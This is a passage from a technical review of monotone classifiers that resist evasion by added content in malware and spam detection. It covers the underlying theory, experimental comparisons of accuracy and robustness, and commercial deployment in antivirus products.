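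Digital signatures raise the same question. The researchers reversed the feature to "not signed by this company" and used it only for well-known signers with at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data. They considered it infeasible for malware authors to obtain such a signature. Microsoft has since named several malware families that abuse trusted certificates, often by impersonating registered businesses to deceive certificate authorities. Restricting the feature to well-known signers excludes most of those certificates, but a signing key stolen from one of these signers would make the researchers' assumption false.

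### Testing the two premises with real attacks

Gimenez and colleagues compared detectors on two feature sets, one chosen to satisfy premise 1 and one, EMBER, that violates it. The first had 40 hand-picked features, including the number of sections, the total entropy of a section, the number of imported functions and signs that someone had removed a signature. They judged that an attacker without the malware's source code would find these features hard to reduce. They trained the detectors on 12,000 malicious programs from 120 families and 12,000 benign ones, and measured AUC on 55,000 malicious programs from 550 families and 4,611 benign ones.

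For each detector they then took 200 malicious programs that it had correctly flagged and ran eight automated attacks on each, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The attacks altered actual Windows programs while preserving what they do, and used only the detector's output. The table gives the share of programs that withstood all eight. (The paper's definition of robustness reads the other way round, but its results make sense only in this direction.)

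| Detector | AUC, hand-picked features | Withstood all attacks | AUC, EMBER | Withstood all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

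With the hand-picked features, no sample evaded either monotone detector, as Proposition 1 predicts, and none evaded the unconstrained network either. The choice of features accounted for nearly all of the resistance to these eight attacks, and the experiment cannot show that the constraint added anything. The constraint does protect the monotone network against untested attacks, which follows from a proof as long as the judgement about the 40 features is right. For the unconstrained network, zero evasions in 200 attempts is still compatible with a true evasion rate of about 1.5%, and a new attack could succeed more often.

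Requiring monotonicity lowered AUC sharply, by about 21 points for the network and 16 for the boosted trees. Gimenez and colleagues preferred the random forest on the hand-picked features, which offers no guarantee.

On EMBER, the constraint lowered AUC by about 4 to 5 points and did not improve security. The monotone network withstood the attacks on 143 of 200 programs, compared with 164 for the unconstrained network. For boosted trees the gap was three programs, too small to be meaningful. A monotone score can still fall when additions dilute the features it relies on. The monotone network was also less accurate, so it probably left more malware just above the threshold, where a small drop in one of those features is enough to evade detection.

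### ERDALT: learning the transformed features

If the original features are fragile, Proposition 2 suggests learning better ones. Gimenez and colleagues built a network for this purpose, called ERDALT ("Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation"). It starts from examples of attacked files and computes the change in features that each attack caused,

$$\delta = \phi(T(P)) - \phi(P),$$

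where $T$ is the transformation. Replacing `CreateFile` with `CreateFileEx` gives $\delta = (-1, +1)$ for the two counts.

The first layer is a linear map $L$ with no bias and no activation. Training pushes $L(\delta)$ to be zero or positive for every known $\delta$. If a new feature is $a$ times the first count plus $b$ times the second, the swap changes it by $b - a$, so $b$ must be at least $a$, as it is in the plain sum, where $a = b = 1$. Monotone layers then turn the new features into a score.

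The proof of robustness relies on $L$ being linear. A series of transformations changes the original features by $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_n$, and therefore changes the new features by

$$L(\delta_1) + L(\delta_2) + \dots + L(\delta_n) \ge 0.$$

The new features never fall, so premise 1 holds for them, and the monotone layers supply premise 2.

The result requires a finite set of possible changes $\delta$, all known during training. Byte shares do not meet this requirement, because the same added text changes the shares of a small file more than those of a large one. Training also enforces the condition on $L(\delta)$ through a penalty, which can leave small violations. Gimenez and colleagues state that ERDALT is robust only empirically.

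On EMBER, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0%, and 96.0% of the programs withstood all eight attacks. With the linear layer but no monotone layers, the AUC was 94.3% and 91.0% of the programs withstood the attacks, so learning new features accounted for more of the improvement than the constraint did. Applying the constraint after the linear layer raised resistance by 5 points, while applying it to the raw features lowered resistance by 10.5 points.

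Simpler methods did about as well with the same 1,033 example attacks. One method discarded every feature whose value had fallen in any of the examples. A random forest trained on the remaining features had an AUC of 95.2%, and no attack succeeded against it, so it beat ERDALT on both measures. No attack succeeded against monotone boosted trees trained on those features either. Their AUC was lower, at 86.7%, but only they are covered by Proposition 1 for the attacks in the examples. *Adversarial training*, which adds attacked files to the training data with the label "malicious", brought resistance to about 95% with no loss of AUC. All these figures are for kinds of attack that the defender had already seen.

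### Later evasions of non-negative MalConv

Attackers have since evaded non-negative MalConv at rates close to 100%. *MAL2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2022) cites three reports of this and adds its own test. If Fleshman and colleagues were right that additions can't help an attacker, one of the premises must have failed in each case.

The first report came out of a public contest in 2019. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants received the code and parameters of three detectors (MalConv, its non-negative version and one based on boosted trees). They had to alter fifty malicious programs so that the programs still worked but evaded as many of the detectors as possible. *Machine learning evasion contest*, by MRG Effitas, the antivirus-testing company that ran the submission site, reports that about 70 people registered and 11 got past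 at least one detector. William Fleshman, first author of the paper that proposed non-negative MalConv, won with all 150 possible evasions. Ceschin and colleagues also achieved all 150. Their changes rearranged the original program as well as adding to it, so premise 1 did not hold.

Premise 2 probably did not hold either. Ceschin and colleagues describe both MalConv versions in the contest as ending in a softmax with one output per class. As explained earlier, non-negative weights do not make the score monotone with that output layer. Ceschin and colleagues also found that adding text from benign programs, without any rearrangement, got many samples past the non-negative detector.

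The contest's non-negative detector was also inaccurate, flagging 88% of the 448 program files in a clean Windows installation and only 55% of a sample of unpacked malware. We can therefore learn little about the method from its results.

The second report is harder to dismiss because its attacks only append content. In *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors*, Ebrahimi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested about 6,300 malicious programs that the detectors had flagged. Appending random bytes got 0.67% of the programs past non-negative MalConv, compared with 12.29% past ordinary MalConv. Appending content from benign programs got 96.04% past the non-negative version and 39.43% past the ordinary one. For content generated by a model trained on benign programs, the rates were 99.97% and 73.24%. The supposedly hardened detector was therefore much easier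 to evade with benign-looking content.

Padding cannot explain this, because random bytes overwrite it just as benign ones do, and the 0.67% achieved with random bytes is close to the 0.6% that Fleshman and colleagues had traced to padding. The benign content itself must have lowered the score, so the score was not monotone. If Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a public version with the softmax output that Ceschin and colleagues describe, that would explain the result. A 2021 successor to MalConv by Raff, Fleshman and others also allows a softmax output with its non-negative training option. Its documentation, copied by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, describes the option as "faulty" for this reason and includes a request not to use it.

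Kargarnovin and colleagues instead blame the embedding, the lookup table that turns bytes into numbers, because it prevents the network from being monotone in its input even if all the table's entries are non-negative. The network is indeed not monotone in byte values, but appending does not change the existing bytes. By the earlier argument about max pooling, appended windows therefore cannot lower the score of a network with a single output, whatever the embedding contains. The embedding also does not explain the gap between random and benign content.

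In their own test, 99.92% of 2,000 altered programs got past non-negative MalConv, compared with 92.85% for the ordinary version. They changed the malware's source code and recompiled it, which produced a very different sequence of bytes, and they suspect that this removed many of the sequences MalConv treats as malicious. The result is evidence about premise 1, because an addition to source code is not an addition to the compiled file. The third report they cite, *Malware Makeover* by Lucas and colleagues (2021), concerns attacks that modify a program's executable bytes, which also fall outside premise 1.

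Kargarnovin and colleagues tested their own detector, Mal2GCN, on the same 2,000 programs. It represents a program as a graph of functions that call one another and counts the system calls and text strings in each function. These features match the attack because adding code to a function can only increase the counts. With non-negative weights throughout, Mal2GCN detected all 2,000 altered programs, compared with 40% without the constraint. Constraining only the final classifier cut detection to under 9%, which supports the earlier argument that the last layer cannot restore evidence already cancelled in the layers before it.

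All 2,000 were variants of one malicious program, so the perfect score is more a check on the proof than an estimate of performance on malware in general. The proof covers additions inside existing functions. Mal2GCN averages over all of a program's functions, so adding a new function can lower the average, just as adding bytes can lower another byte's share. Kargarnovin and colleagues also list packing, encrypted strings and libraries loaded only at run time as ways to hide features from any detector that doesn't run the program.

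### Whether the guarantee raises the attacker's costs

Defenders of the method do not claim that it stops every attack. Fleshman and colleagues argue that attackers use additions because they are easy and effective, so blocking them forces attackers to do the harder work of removing or modifying features. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* states the goal as raising attackers' costs enough, with luck, to make attacks unprofitable. Both arguments are plausible, but neither work measured the effort or expense of the harder attacks.

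Microsoft reported in 2019 that one of its monotone models was protecting about 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model had caught. Many real attackers had evidently not moved on to the harder method, although they may not have known that they needed to. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that PDF detectors proven to resist certain changes were also harder to evade with attacks the proof did not cover. Gimenez and colleagues add that attackers differ in what they can do. Off-the-shelf tools can add sections to any program, but removing an import requires the source code, which criminals who rent malware as a service may not have.

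Malware writers do have it, though, and they may need to make the extra effort only once. Ceschin and colleagues automated their changes and applied them to all fifty contest programs. Once such a tool exists, changing another file takes almost no work. Packing is easier still, and Fleshman and colleagues acknowledge that malware writers often pack their programs anyway, so those writers already use the supposedly harder method. The argument is weakest for spam, because rewording a message takes no technical skill.

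The value of the guarantee also depends on the defender's other tools. MRG Effitas observes that traditional signature scanning, which looks for known byte patterns, still catches most malware with data appended to the end of the file. Packers remain the most common way to evade signatures, and most machine-learning detectors do not unpack files before scoring them. So a monotone detector that reads only the file tends to miss the same malware as a signature scanner. It would add more protection if it used features from an unpacked or running program, as the execution-log detector in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* does. An attacker would then have to keep the program from misbehaving while it is being monitored, which some malware does by checking whether it is in a test environment.

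## Tests on malware and spam: evasion prevented and accuracy lost

Most of the evidence on how well the constraint prevents evasion and how much it reduces accuracy comes from five studies, four from 2018 and one from 2019. Fleshman and colleagues tested two detectors of Windows malware and two spam filters. Alex Kouzemtchenko, in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, used a neural network that classifies Android apps. Two papers report on monotone boosted trees: *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* for Windows programs, and *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* for PDF files. The fifth study, on execution logs, measured only AUC and is not in the table.

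Each cell gives the result without the constraint, then with it. The false positive rates in the first four rows are calculated from the published precision and recall, as explained below.

| Detector | Evasion rate under additions | Accuracy | Malicious items missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, Windows programs | 95.4% → 0.6% | 94.1% → 89.4% | 2.8% → 11.2% | about 9% → 9% |
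| Byte sequences, Windows programs | 100% → 0% | 95.5% → 91.1% | 1.3% → 11.5% | about 8% → 8% |
| Spam filter, 2006 mail | 100% → 0% | 96.5% → 82.6% | 0.7% → 18.0% | about 5% → 15% |
| Spam filter, 2007 mail | 100% → 0% | 99.7% → 93.6% | 0.1% → 6.0% | about 0.2% → 7% |
| Neural network, Android apps | 96.7% → 0% | not reported | 6.29% → 6.29% | 0.21% → 0.75% |
| Boosted trees, Windows programs | not tested | not reported | 25.4% → 38.1% | 0.9% → 1.0% |
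| Neural network → monotone trees, PDF files | 100% → 0% | 99.95% → 99.04% | 0.03% → 0.3% | 0.07% → 1.78% |

### Windows malware

Fleshman and colleagues trained their malware detectors on 2 million files and tested them on 80,000 others. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector but could only add content to files. To attack MalConv, they appended a section of increasing size to 1,000 malicious files, with content chosen to lower the score. Evasion stopped rising once the section exceeded a quarter of the file's size, by which point 95.4% of the files passed as benign. The other 4.6% were still detected because their scores were so close to 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly 1, so the attack had no gradient to follow. Fleshman and colleagues point out that a persistent attacker could work around this, so the unconstrained detector had essentially no resistance. Against the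 constrained version, 0.6% of the files evaded detection, through the padding flaw described earlier.

Their second detector is much simpler. It checks which six-byte sequences a file contains, and logistic regression gives each sequence a weight. Training started with the million most common sequences and used the *lasso*, a penalty that drives unhelpful weights to exactly zero, which left about 67,000 in use. Adding the 41 sequences with the most negative weights, at most 246 bytes in total, got every malicious file past the detector. In the constrained version, no sequence has a negative weight, so adding sequences can't make a file look less malicious.

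Accuracy on unaltered files fell by 4.7 points for MalConv and 4.4 for the byte-sequence detector. Fleshman and colleagues argue that the loss was mainly in recall. If features can only count towards malice, some malicious files will not contain enough evidence to reach the threshold. The researchers consider this the right kind of loss for a security product, whose makers would rather miss some malware than block legitimate programs.

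The claim is correct for these two detectors. The published accuracy, precision and recall are roughly consistent with a test set containing equal numbers of malicious and benign files. On such a test set, false positives hardly change, while the share of malware missed rises from 2.8% to 11.2% for MalConv and from 1.3% to 11.5% for the other detector.

Neither detector was close to commercial quality, with or without the constraint. They wrongly flagged 8 or 9 in every hundred benign files. Kaspersky's 2021 white paper *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* warns that even one false positive in a million benign files can have serious consequences for users. Fleshman and colleagues expected this objection and replied that they lacked the training data that antivirus companies have.

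### Spam filters

For spam, Fleshman and colleagues used two public collections from TREC, a series of evaluations of text-processing systems. The 2006 collection has 37,822 messages and the 2007 one has 75,419. The features were the presence or absence of each collection's 10,000 most common words. On each collection, they trained one ordinary logistic regression filter with the lasso and one with non-negative weights.

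The attacker again knew all the weights and added the words whose weights were most negative. Seven added words got every spam message past the ordinary 2006 filter, and four were enough for the 2007 filter. Lowd and Meek's attackers, who could only send test messages, had needed nine words to get half of the blocked spam through a similar filter. Adding words did not help the attacker against the filters constrained to non-negative weights.

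Accuracy fell by 13.9 points on the 2006 mail and 6.1 points on the 2007 mail. Fleshman and colleagues still prefer the result to earlier defences. When spammers added good words to the 2006 mail, the best method that Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge tested in 2008 reached 0.772 precision and 0.743 recall. The constrained filter reached 0.912 and 0.820 on unaltered mail. The comparison is fair in that respect because adding words to spam can't lower the filter's recall or create false positives.

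### How much legitimate mail the constrained filters block

The paper's table of spam results gives precision and recall but not the false positive rate, which can be calculated from them if the numbers of spam and legitimate messages are known. Let $S$ be the number of spam messages, $H$ the number of legitimate messages, $R$ the recall and $P$ the precision.

1. The filter catches $RS$ spam messages.
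2. These make up a share $P$ of everything it flags, so it flags $RS/P$ messages in all.
3. The difference, $RS/P - RS$, is the number of legitimate messages it flags by mistake.
4. Dividing by $H$ gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{RS}{H}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

According to Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007), the English collection has 24,912 spam messages and 12,910 legitimate ones. With recall $R = 0.820$ and precision $P = 0.912$, the constrained filter would catch 20,428 spam messages and wrongly flag 1,971 legitimate ones, or 15.3% of all legitimate messages. The ordinary filter, with $R = 0.993$ and $P = 0.974$, would wrongly flag 660, or 5.1%. Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (2007) puts the 2007 collection at 50,199 spam messages and 25,220 legitimate ones. For that collection, the share wrongly flagged would be 7.4%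 with the constraint and 0.2% without it.

The calculation assumes that the test messages had the same proportion of spam as the whole collection, which is 66%. This looks right for the constrained 2006 filter, whose published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other if 67% of the test messages were spam.

The published figures for the ordinary 2006 filter are harder to reconcile, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 97.8%, not the published 96.5%. If the accuracy is right and the precision wrong, the filter flagged about 9% of legitimate mail instead of 5%. The published AUC is more consistent with 5%. An AUC computed from yes/no verdicts instead of scores equals the average of recall and the share of legitimate mail let through, and the published spam AUCs look like such averages. If they are, the 2006 filters flagged 15.0% of legitimate mail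 with the constraint and 5.1% without it, whatever the proportion of spam.

Scaled to the whole 2006 collection, the constrained filter misses about 4,300 more spam messages and blocks about 1,300 more legitimate ones, so by number of errors the loss is again mainly in recall. But users mind a blocked legitimate message far more than a missed spam message. Even at the mildest penalty that Dalvi and colleagues used, 10 points for a blocked legitimate message against 1 for a missed spam message, the total penalty for the extra false positives is three times that for the extra misses. Raising the threshold could bring false positives back to 5%, but would let more than 18% of spam through. The argument that the constraint causes the less harmful kind of error therefore holds for the two malware detectors but not for spam.

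### Android apps

Kouzemtchenko's results go against the recall claim even more clearly. He rebuilt the Android network of Grosse and colleagues, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, and trained it on DREBIN. His attack switched on manifest features one at a time and never switched any off. It got 96.7% of malicious apps past the ordinary network and none past the constrained one.

Both networks missed 6.29% of unaltered malware, but the false positive rate rose from 0.21% to 0.75%. Kouzemtchenko describes this as no significant loss of accuracy, which is fair because both false positive rates are small. The effect on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is larger because benign apps outnumber malicious ones by 22 to 1 in DREBIN. In a test set with those proportions, precision would fall from about 95% to 85%.

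The constrained network also made 30 passes over the training data, compared with 10 for the ordinary one. The extra training may have helped it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of constraining the weights. The softer penalties described earlier did worse.

He also tested *defensive distillation*, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network outputs. It seemed at first to stop the attack almost completely, but when he gave a distilled network altered apps that had fooled the unprotected one, 95.3% of them fooled it too. Distillation had hidden the gradients that the attack follows without removing the weakness. A non-negative network doesn't have this problem, because no addition to a malicious app it detects can make it miss that app, however the attacker searches.

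Later Android tests were less encouraging about accuracy. Herzog and colleagues found in 2026 that additions to apps never evaded monotone detectors, but these detectors often did significantly worse on unaltered apps.

### A million Windows programs over time

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* describes a test that followed Windows malware over time. The researchers used 1.1 million programs submitted between 2011 and 2014 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They labelled a program malicious if at least four products flagged it.

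A detector in use has to classify programs that appeared after its training, so the researchers split the data by date. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. On average, the monotone trees detected 61.9% of malware and the ordinary trees 74.6%. The researchers describe this difference of about 13 points as the detection lost in exchange for security. It ranged from 8 points at one date to 20 at another.

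The 13-point loss combines the effects of the monotonicity constraint and the missing features. The researchers trained only the monotone detector on the reduced set of features described earlier, about half of the original 200,000. They did not train ordinary trees on the reduced set or monotone trees on the full set, so their results can't separate the two effects. The total is still the relevant number for a defender who wants the guarantee, because monotone trees that used easily changed features would not provide it.

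They ran no attacks, so the detector's security depends on the proof and on their judgement of each feature. The two features the monotone trees used most often illustrate this. One was a reputation rating from the antivirus company Symantec, based on how often other people had run the program. An attacker would find it hard to build a good reputation for new malware. The other was whether the program was packed, which, as noted earlier, attackers may have a reason to change.

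Monotonicity also did little to keep the detector accurate on newer programs. The monotone detector trained on data up to March 2013 detected 57% of malware at first, with 1% false positives. On programs from early February 2014, it detected 49%, with 9% false positives. The ordinary detector's detection rate fell from 68% to 58%, and its false positives rose to almost 10%. Much of the problem seems to come from benign programs that differ from those in the training data, which a guarantee about added content doesn't address.

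#### Running both detectors

The same researchers tried to combine the ordinary detector's accuracy with the monotone detector's robustness by flagging a program if either detector flags it. Since false positives from both count, each detector needs a stricter threshold. They set the monotone detector's false positive rate to about 0.5% and adjusted the ordinary one to bring the combined rate to about 1%.

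On average over the five dates, the combination detected 75.2% of malware, compared with 74.6% for the ordinary detector, and had a slightly higher false positive rate. The monotone part alone detected 56.0%, and no permitted change can hide those programs. The other 19% depend on the ordinary detector, so an attacker may be able to hide them.

| Detector | Detected, no attack | Detected whatever the attacker adds | False positives |
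|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | no guarantee | 0.9% |
| Monotone | 61.9% | 61.9% | 1.0% |
| Either one flags | 75.2% | at least 56.0% | 1.0% |

The combination gives up about 6 points of guaranteed detection and recovers all 13 points lost on unaltered files. That looks like a good trade for a defender who expects some attackers to use additions and many not to. It also makes the loss from adding security much smaller than the headline figure suggests, at least for malware.

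Fleshman and colleagues suggested a different pairing, in which the ordinary detector handles normal traffic and the constrained one takes over during an attack. They proposed switching when the constrained detector's confidence drops, because they saw it drop sharply on attacked files. They did not test this scheme, which would avoid adding the two detectors' false positives together but could switch at the wrong time.

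### Verdicts while a program runs

A detector that watches a running program has to stop malware before it does damage, and it can't reverse that decision if the program later looks harmless. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* addresses this problem. Its researchers, most of them at Kaspersky, trained on 2.9 million execution logs and tested on 1.2 million, all from the company's test environment.

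Their ordinary network groups related events in a log into patterns, turns each pattern into a list of numbers, and summarizes these lists by their minimum, maximum and average. For the monotone version, they replaced every weight with its absolute value and summarized the lists only by their maximum. They also redefined patterns so that a new event can extend existing patterns or create new ones but never remove any. Without this change, the features could have fallen as the log grew, even though the network was monotone in them.

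On complete logs, the ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.999998 and a monotone network of the same size reached 0.992. The best monotone version, a min-max network, reached 0.994. Out of a million pairs of one malicious and one benign log, the ordinary network ranked about 2 in the wrong order, and the monotone network of the same size about 7,900. This is a large loss of accuracy for a product that must produce very few false positives.

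Scoring each log line by line reversed the comparison. A real-time detector stops a program as soon as its score crosses the threshold, so the result depends on the highest score the program reaches at any point. A monotone network's score is always highest at the end of the log, so its AUC did not change. The ordinary network's AUC dropped to 0.511, barely better than guessing. It had learned to lower scores in response to harmless activity, and benign programs often scored high before enough of that activity had accumulated.

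The researchers computed the 0.511 on only 1,000 logs because scoring every partial log takes so long, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. A fairer criticism is that the ordinary network had trained only on complete logs. Training it on partial logs would require labelling them, and the right label is unclear because a malicious program may behave harmlessly for a long time. Waiting before giving a verdict would also help the ordinary network, but it would let malware run for longer.

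In one example, the monotone score rose steadily as ransomware encrypted files one after another. It crossed the threshold after about 350 events, early enough to save the rest of the files. Monotonicity is useful here even if no attacker tries to evade the detector. The researchers did not test evasion attacks.

### PDF malware

The PDF study is a useful outside test because it trained its monotone trees as a baseline for another method. The objects in a PDF form a hierarchy, and each of the 3,514 yes/no features records whether the file has an object at a particular place in that hierarchy. The training set was small, with about 13,000 files.

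An ordinary neural network was almost perfect on unaltered files, but an attack that altered feature lists, and could only insert objects, evaded it every time. Monotone trees still detected about 99% of malicious test files whatever an attacker inserted. The loss of accuracy was again mainly in false positives. The ordinary network flagged about 2 of the 2,698 benign test files and the version with 100 monotone trees about 48, while the number of malicious files missed rose only from about 1 to 11. Part of this difference could come from using trees instead of a network, rather than from monotonicity.

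*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* gives evidence that the large loss of accuracy comes from demanding full protection. The researchers also trained networks without monotonicity to resist specified changes. One trained to withstand unlimited insertions had a false positive rate of 1.93%, close to that of the monotone trees. Another, trained to withstand insertions into only one main branch of the PDF's tree structure at a time, had a rate of 0.59%.

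Monotone trees did much worse against attacks that removed content. If an attacker could delete any one main branch, the researchers could prove that the verdict would survive for only 6–9% of malicious files with monotone trees, compared with 90% with the ordinary network. These figures overstate the danger, because some of the deletions would also remove the malicious code and leave a harmless file. But in a test with working malware, an attack that moved the malicious code elsewhere in the file evaded the monotone trees every time, changing at most ten features. The trees had detected the code partly by its location, and moving it switched those features off.

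Another attack placed malicious code in a benign document. The ordinary network detected none of the 250 resulting files, and the monotone trees detected 48.8%. The benign material could not lower the trees' score, but in about half of the files the malicious code alone did not raise it to the detection threshold.

### Use in commercial antivirus software

Microsoft added its first monotone model to Defender, its antivirus product, in late 2018, and credited the work on VirusTotal files as the inspiration. Attackers had traditionally adjusted new malware offline until antivirus products missed it before releasing it. Microsoft had already made this harder by running many of its models on its own servers, where it could watch attackers test malware against them. The monotone models added a defence against attackers who add features typical of clean files to their malware.

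The first monotone models used logistic regression. By mid-2019 Microsoft had three monotone models, aimed at different kinds of attack. They detected less malware overall than the ordinary models, as in the experiments, but Microsoft kept them because they caught malware that the others missed, including files with valid digital signatures. Microsoft also expected them to stop an attack that researchers had just demonstrated, in which text from a computer game made well-known malware look benign to a machine-learning detector.

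The figure of 200,000 protected devices a month, mentioned earlier, refers to only one of the three models. It counts devices, not distinct malicious files, so it can't be converted into a detection rate or compared with the experimental results. It still shows that a less accurate model can be valuable alongside more accurate ones.

Microsoft feeds the outputs of its models into a further model, which makes the final decision. Under the either-one rule, a flag from the monotone detector is always enough for a detection. A further model could in principle learn to overrule that flag when the ordinary detectors give low scores, and an attacker can lower those scores by adding content. The guarantee then extends to the final verdict only if the further model is itself monotone and its other inputs can't fall, or if a separate rule protects the monotone detector's flag.

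Microsoft and Kaspersky both kept using monotonic models. Microsoft's Defender documentation, in a version written after a 2023 industry evaluation, still lists "adversary-hardened monotonic models" among the models that check suspicious files before they run. Kaspersky's 2021 white paper describes a network for monitoring running programs in which all weights are positive and all activations monotone. The paper gives two reasons for this design besides preventing evasion. A score that never falls should make false alarms from passing fluctuations less likely, and analysts can see which event pushed a program over the threshold, which makes the remaining false alarms easier to correct.

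## Why monotone detectors lose accuracy, and designs that lose less

In the tests so far, monotone detectors made more errors on unaltered files than unconstrained ones did. Some of those errors follow from monotonicity itself, so every monotone detector that reads the same features must make them. Others come from how a particular model enforces monotonicity, and a better design can avoid them. Keeping every weight in a network non-negative tends to lose more accuracy than other ways of making the score monotone.

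### Conflicting pairs

Suppose a malicious app has the features {a, b} and a benign app has {a, b, c}. Because the benign app has every feature the malicious one has, a monotone detector must score it at least as high, so the detector cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the benign one.

An unconstrained detector can classify both apps correctly by giving c a negative weight, but an attacker can then evade it by adding c to the malicious app. If attackers can add any feature, every detector that resists additions, monotone or not, must misclassify at least one of the two apps. Avoiding that error requires different features.

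The same reasoning gives the smallest number of errors a monotone detector can make on a whole training set. Whenever a benign file has all the features of a malicious file, the detector must misclassify at least one of the two. The minimum is the size of the smallest set of files that includes at least one from every such pair.

Conversely, if we remove any set of files that touches every link, no conflicts remain among the other files. A detector can then classify all of those correctly by flagging each file that contains all the features of at least one remaining malicious file. This rule is monotone because adding features cannot undo a match. The minimum number of errors is therefore the size of the smallest set of files that touches every link, called a *minimum vertex cover*.

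Here is an example with seven apps:

| App | Label | Features | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | malicious | a, b | B1, B2, B3 |
| M2 | malicious | a, d | B2 |
| M3 | malicious | e | none |
| B1 | benign | a, b, c | M1 |
| B2 | benign | a, b, d | M1, M2 |
| B3 | benign | a, b, c, f | M1 |
| B4 | benign | c, f | none |

M1 is in three of the four links, and the fourth is between M2 and B2, so two errors are enough, one on M1 and one on either M2 or B2. One error is not enough, because the links M1–B1 and M2–B2 have no app in common and each needs its own error.

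Several detectors reach this minimum of two errors, so the defender can trade missed malware for false alarms. One flags only apps with e and misses M1 and M2. Another flags apps with e and apps with both a and d, so it misses M1 and wrongly flags B2. A detector that catches all three malicious apps must also flag B1, B2 and B3, which makes three errors.

Finding a minimum vertex cover is hard in general but much easier here, because links only join a malicious file to a benign one. By Kőnig's theorem, the smallest cover is then the same size as the largest collection of links that share no file. *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* (2025) uses this result for yes/no functions, and *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs* (2026) gives the version for numerical scores. Tao (2025), in *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations*, calls the minimum the *optimal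 monotone error* and notes that, once all the labels are known, an algorithm can find a classifier that attains it in polynomial time. But Tao also proves that any method that reliably finds such a classifier needs a number of labels proportional to the size of the dataset, even with a single feature.

Some training methods use the same graph to clean the data before training. The survey *Monotonic classification* (2018) describes one that changes the fewest labels needed to remove every conflict. This can help a model that needs consistent training data, but it doesn't reduce errors against the original labels.

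Files with identical features and opposite labels also count as conflicts, although no detector, monotone or not, could separate them, so part of the bound may have nothing to do with monotonicity. Adding features to the list can remove conflicts but never create them. If a benign file contains everything in a malicious one according to a long list of features, this stays true when features are removed from the list. A detector that uses only a few thousand selected features may therefore have conflicts that a longer list would resolve.

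### What non-negative weights rule out

A ReLU network with non-negative weights can compute only *convex* functions, so it cannot compute every monotone function. A function is convex if its value halfway between any two inputs is at most the average of its values at those inputs. Weighted sums of convex functions stay convex if no weight is negative, and applying a ReLU keeps them convex because the ReLU is itself convex and never decreases. As Sartor and colleagues explain, adding layers therefore doesn't remove this restriction.

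The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is monotone but not convex. It equals 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.5 at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), where a convex function with the same two values could be at most 0. A non-negative ReLU network is convex, so it must be off by at least 0.25 at one or more of these three points. If its error were at most $\varepsilon$ at all three, convexity would require $0.5 - \varepsilon \le \varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon \ge 0.25$.

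Convexity limits the network's verdicts as well as its scores. Suppose a detector should flag programs that open at least 10 files *and* contact at least 10 network addresses. It should clear programs with counts (20, 0) and (0, 20) but flag the one halfway between them, (10, 10). To clear the first two, the network must score both below the threshold. A convex score at (10, 10) is at most the average of those two scores, so the network clears that program too, however many neurons it has.

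Non-negative ReLU networks cannot closely approximate even some convex monotone functions. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves this for $\max(x_1, x_2)$, even when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Raising the inputs of such a network can switch neurons on but never off, so the effect of each feature never shrinks as other features increase. With $\max(x_1, x_2)$, however, raising $x_2$ above $x_1$ removes the effect of a small increase in $x_1$. In a non-negative ReLU network, one sign of malware can therefore strengthen the effect of another but cannot make it redundant.

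The functions that remain can require deep or large networks. Bakaev and colleagues describe a function of $n$ inputs that needs $n$ hidden layers if no weight is negative, while an unconstrained network needs only two. *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* (2024) derives exponential lower bounds on the size of monotone networks.

#### Activations that level off

The convexity comes from the ReLU, which never levels off as its input grows. Classic results on monotone networks instead used a threshold activation, which jumps from 0 to 1. In 2010 Daniels and Velikova showed that non-negative threshold networks can approximate any monotone function, but the number of layers grew with the number of inputs. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) showed that four layers are enough for any number of inputs, though a monotone network may need many more neurons than an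 unconstrained one. Thresholds have no useful gradient for training, so practical networks use smooth bounded functions such as the sigmoid, which cause the slow learning described earlier.

In 2025 Sartor and colleagues showed that an activation needs to level off on only one side, provided the side alternates from layer to layer. The ReLU is flat for negative inputs, and its mirror image, $\min(0, z)$, is flat for positive ones. With three hidden layers that alternate between the two, a non-negative network can match any monotone function at any finite set of points. The rule about files and addresses then needs just two layers of activations:

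$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 + \min(0,\, x_1 - 10) + \min(0,\, x_2 - 10)\big).$$

For whole-number counts, this equals 1 if both counts are at least 10, and 0 otherwise. Every weight is +1. Sartor and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network with at least four layers can approximate any monotone function if its weights are all zero or negative, because the sign changes have the same effect as the mirrored activation.

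#### Yes/no features are a special case

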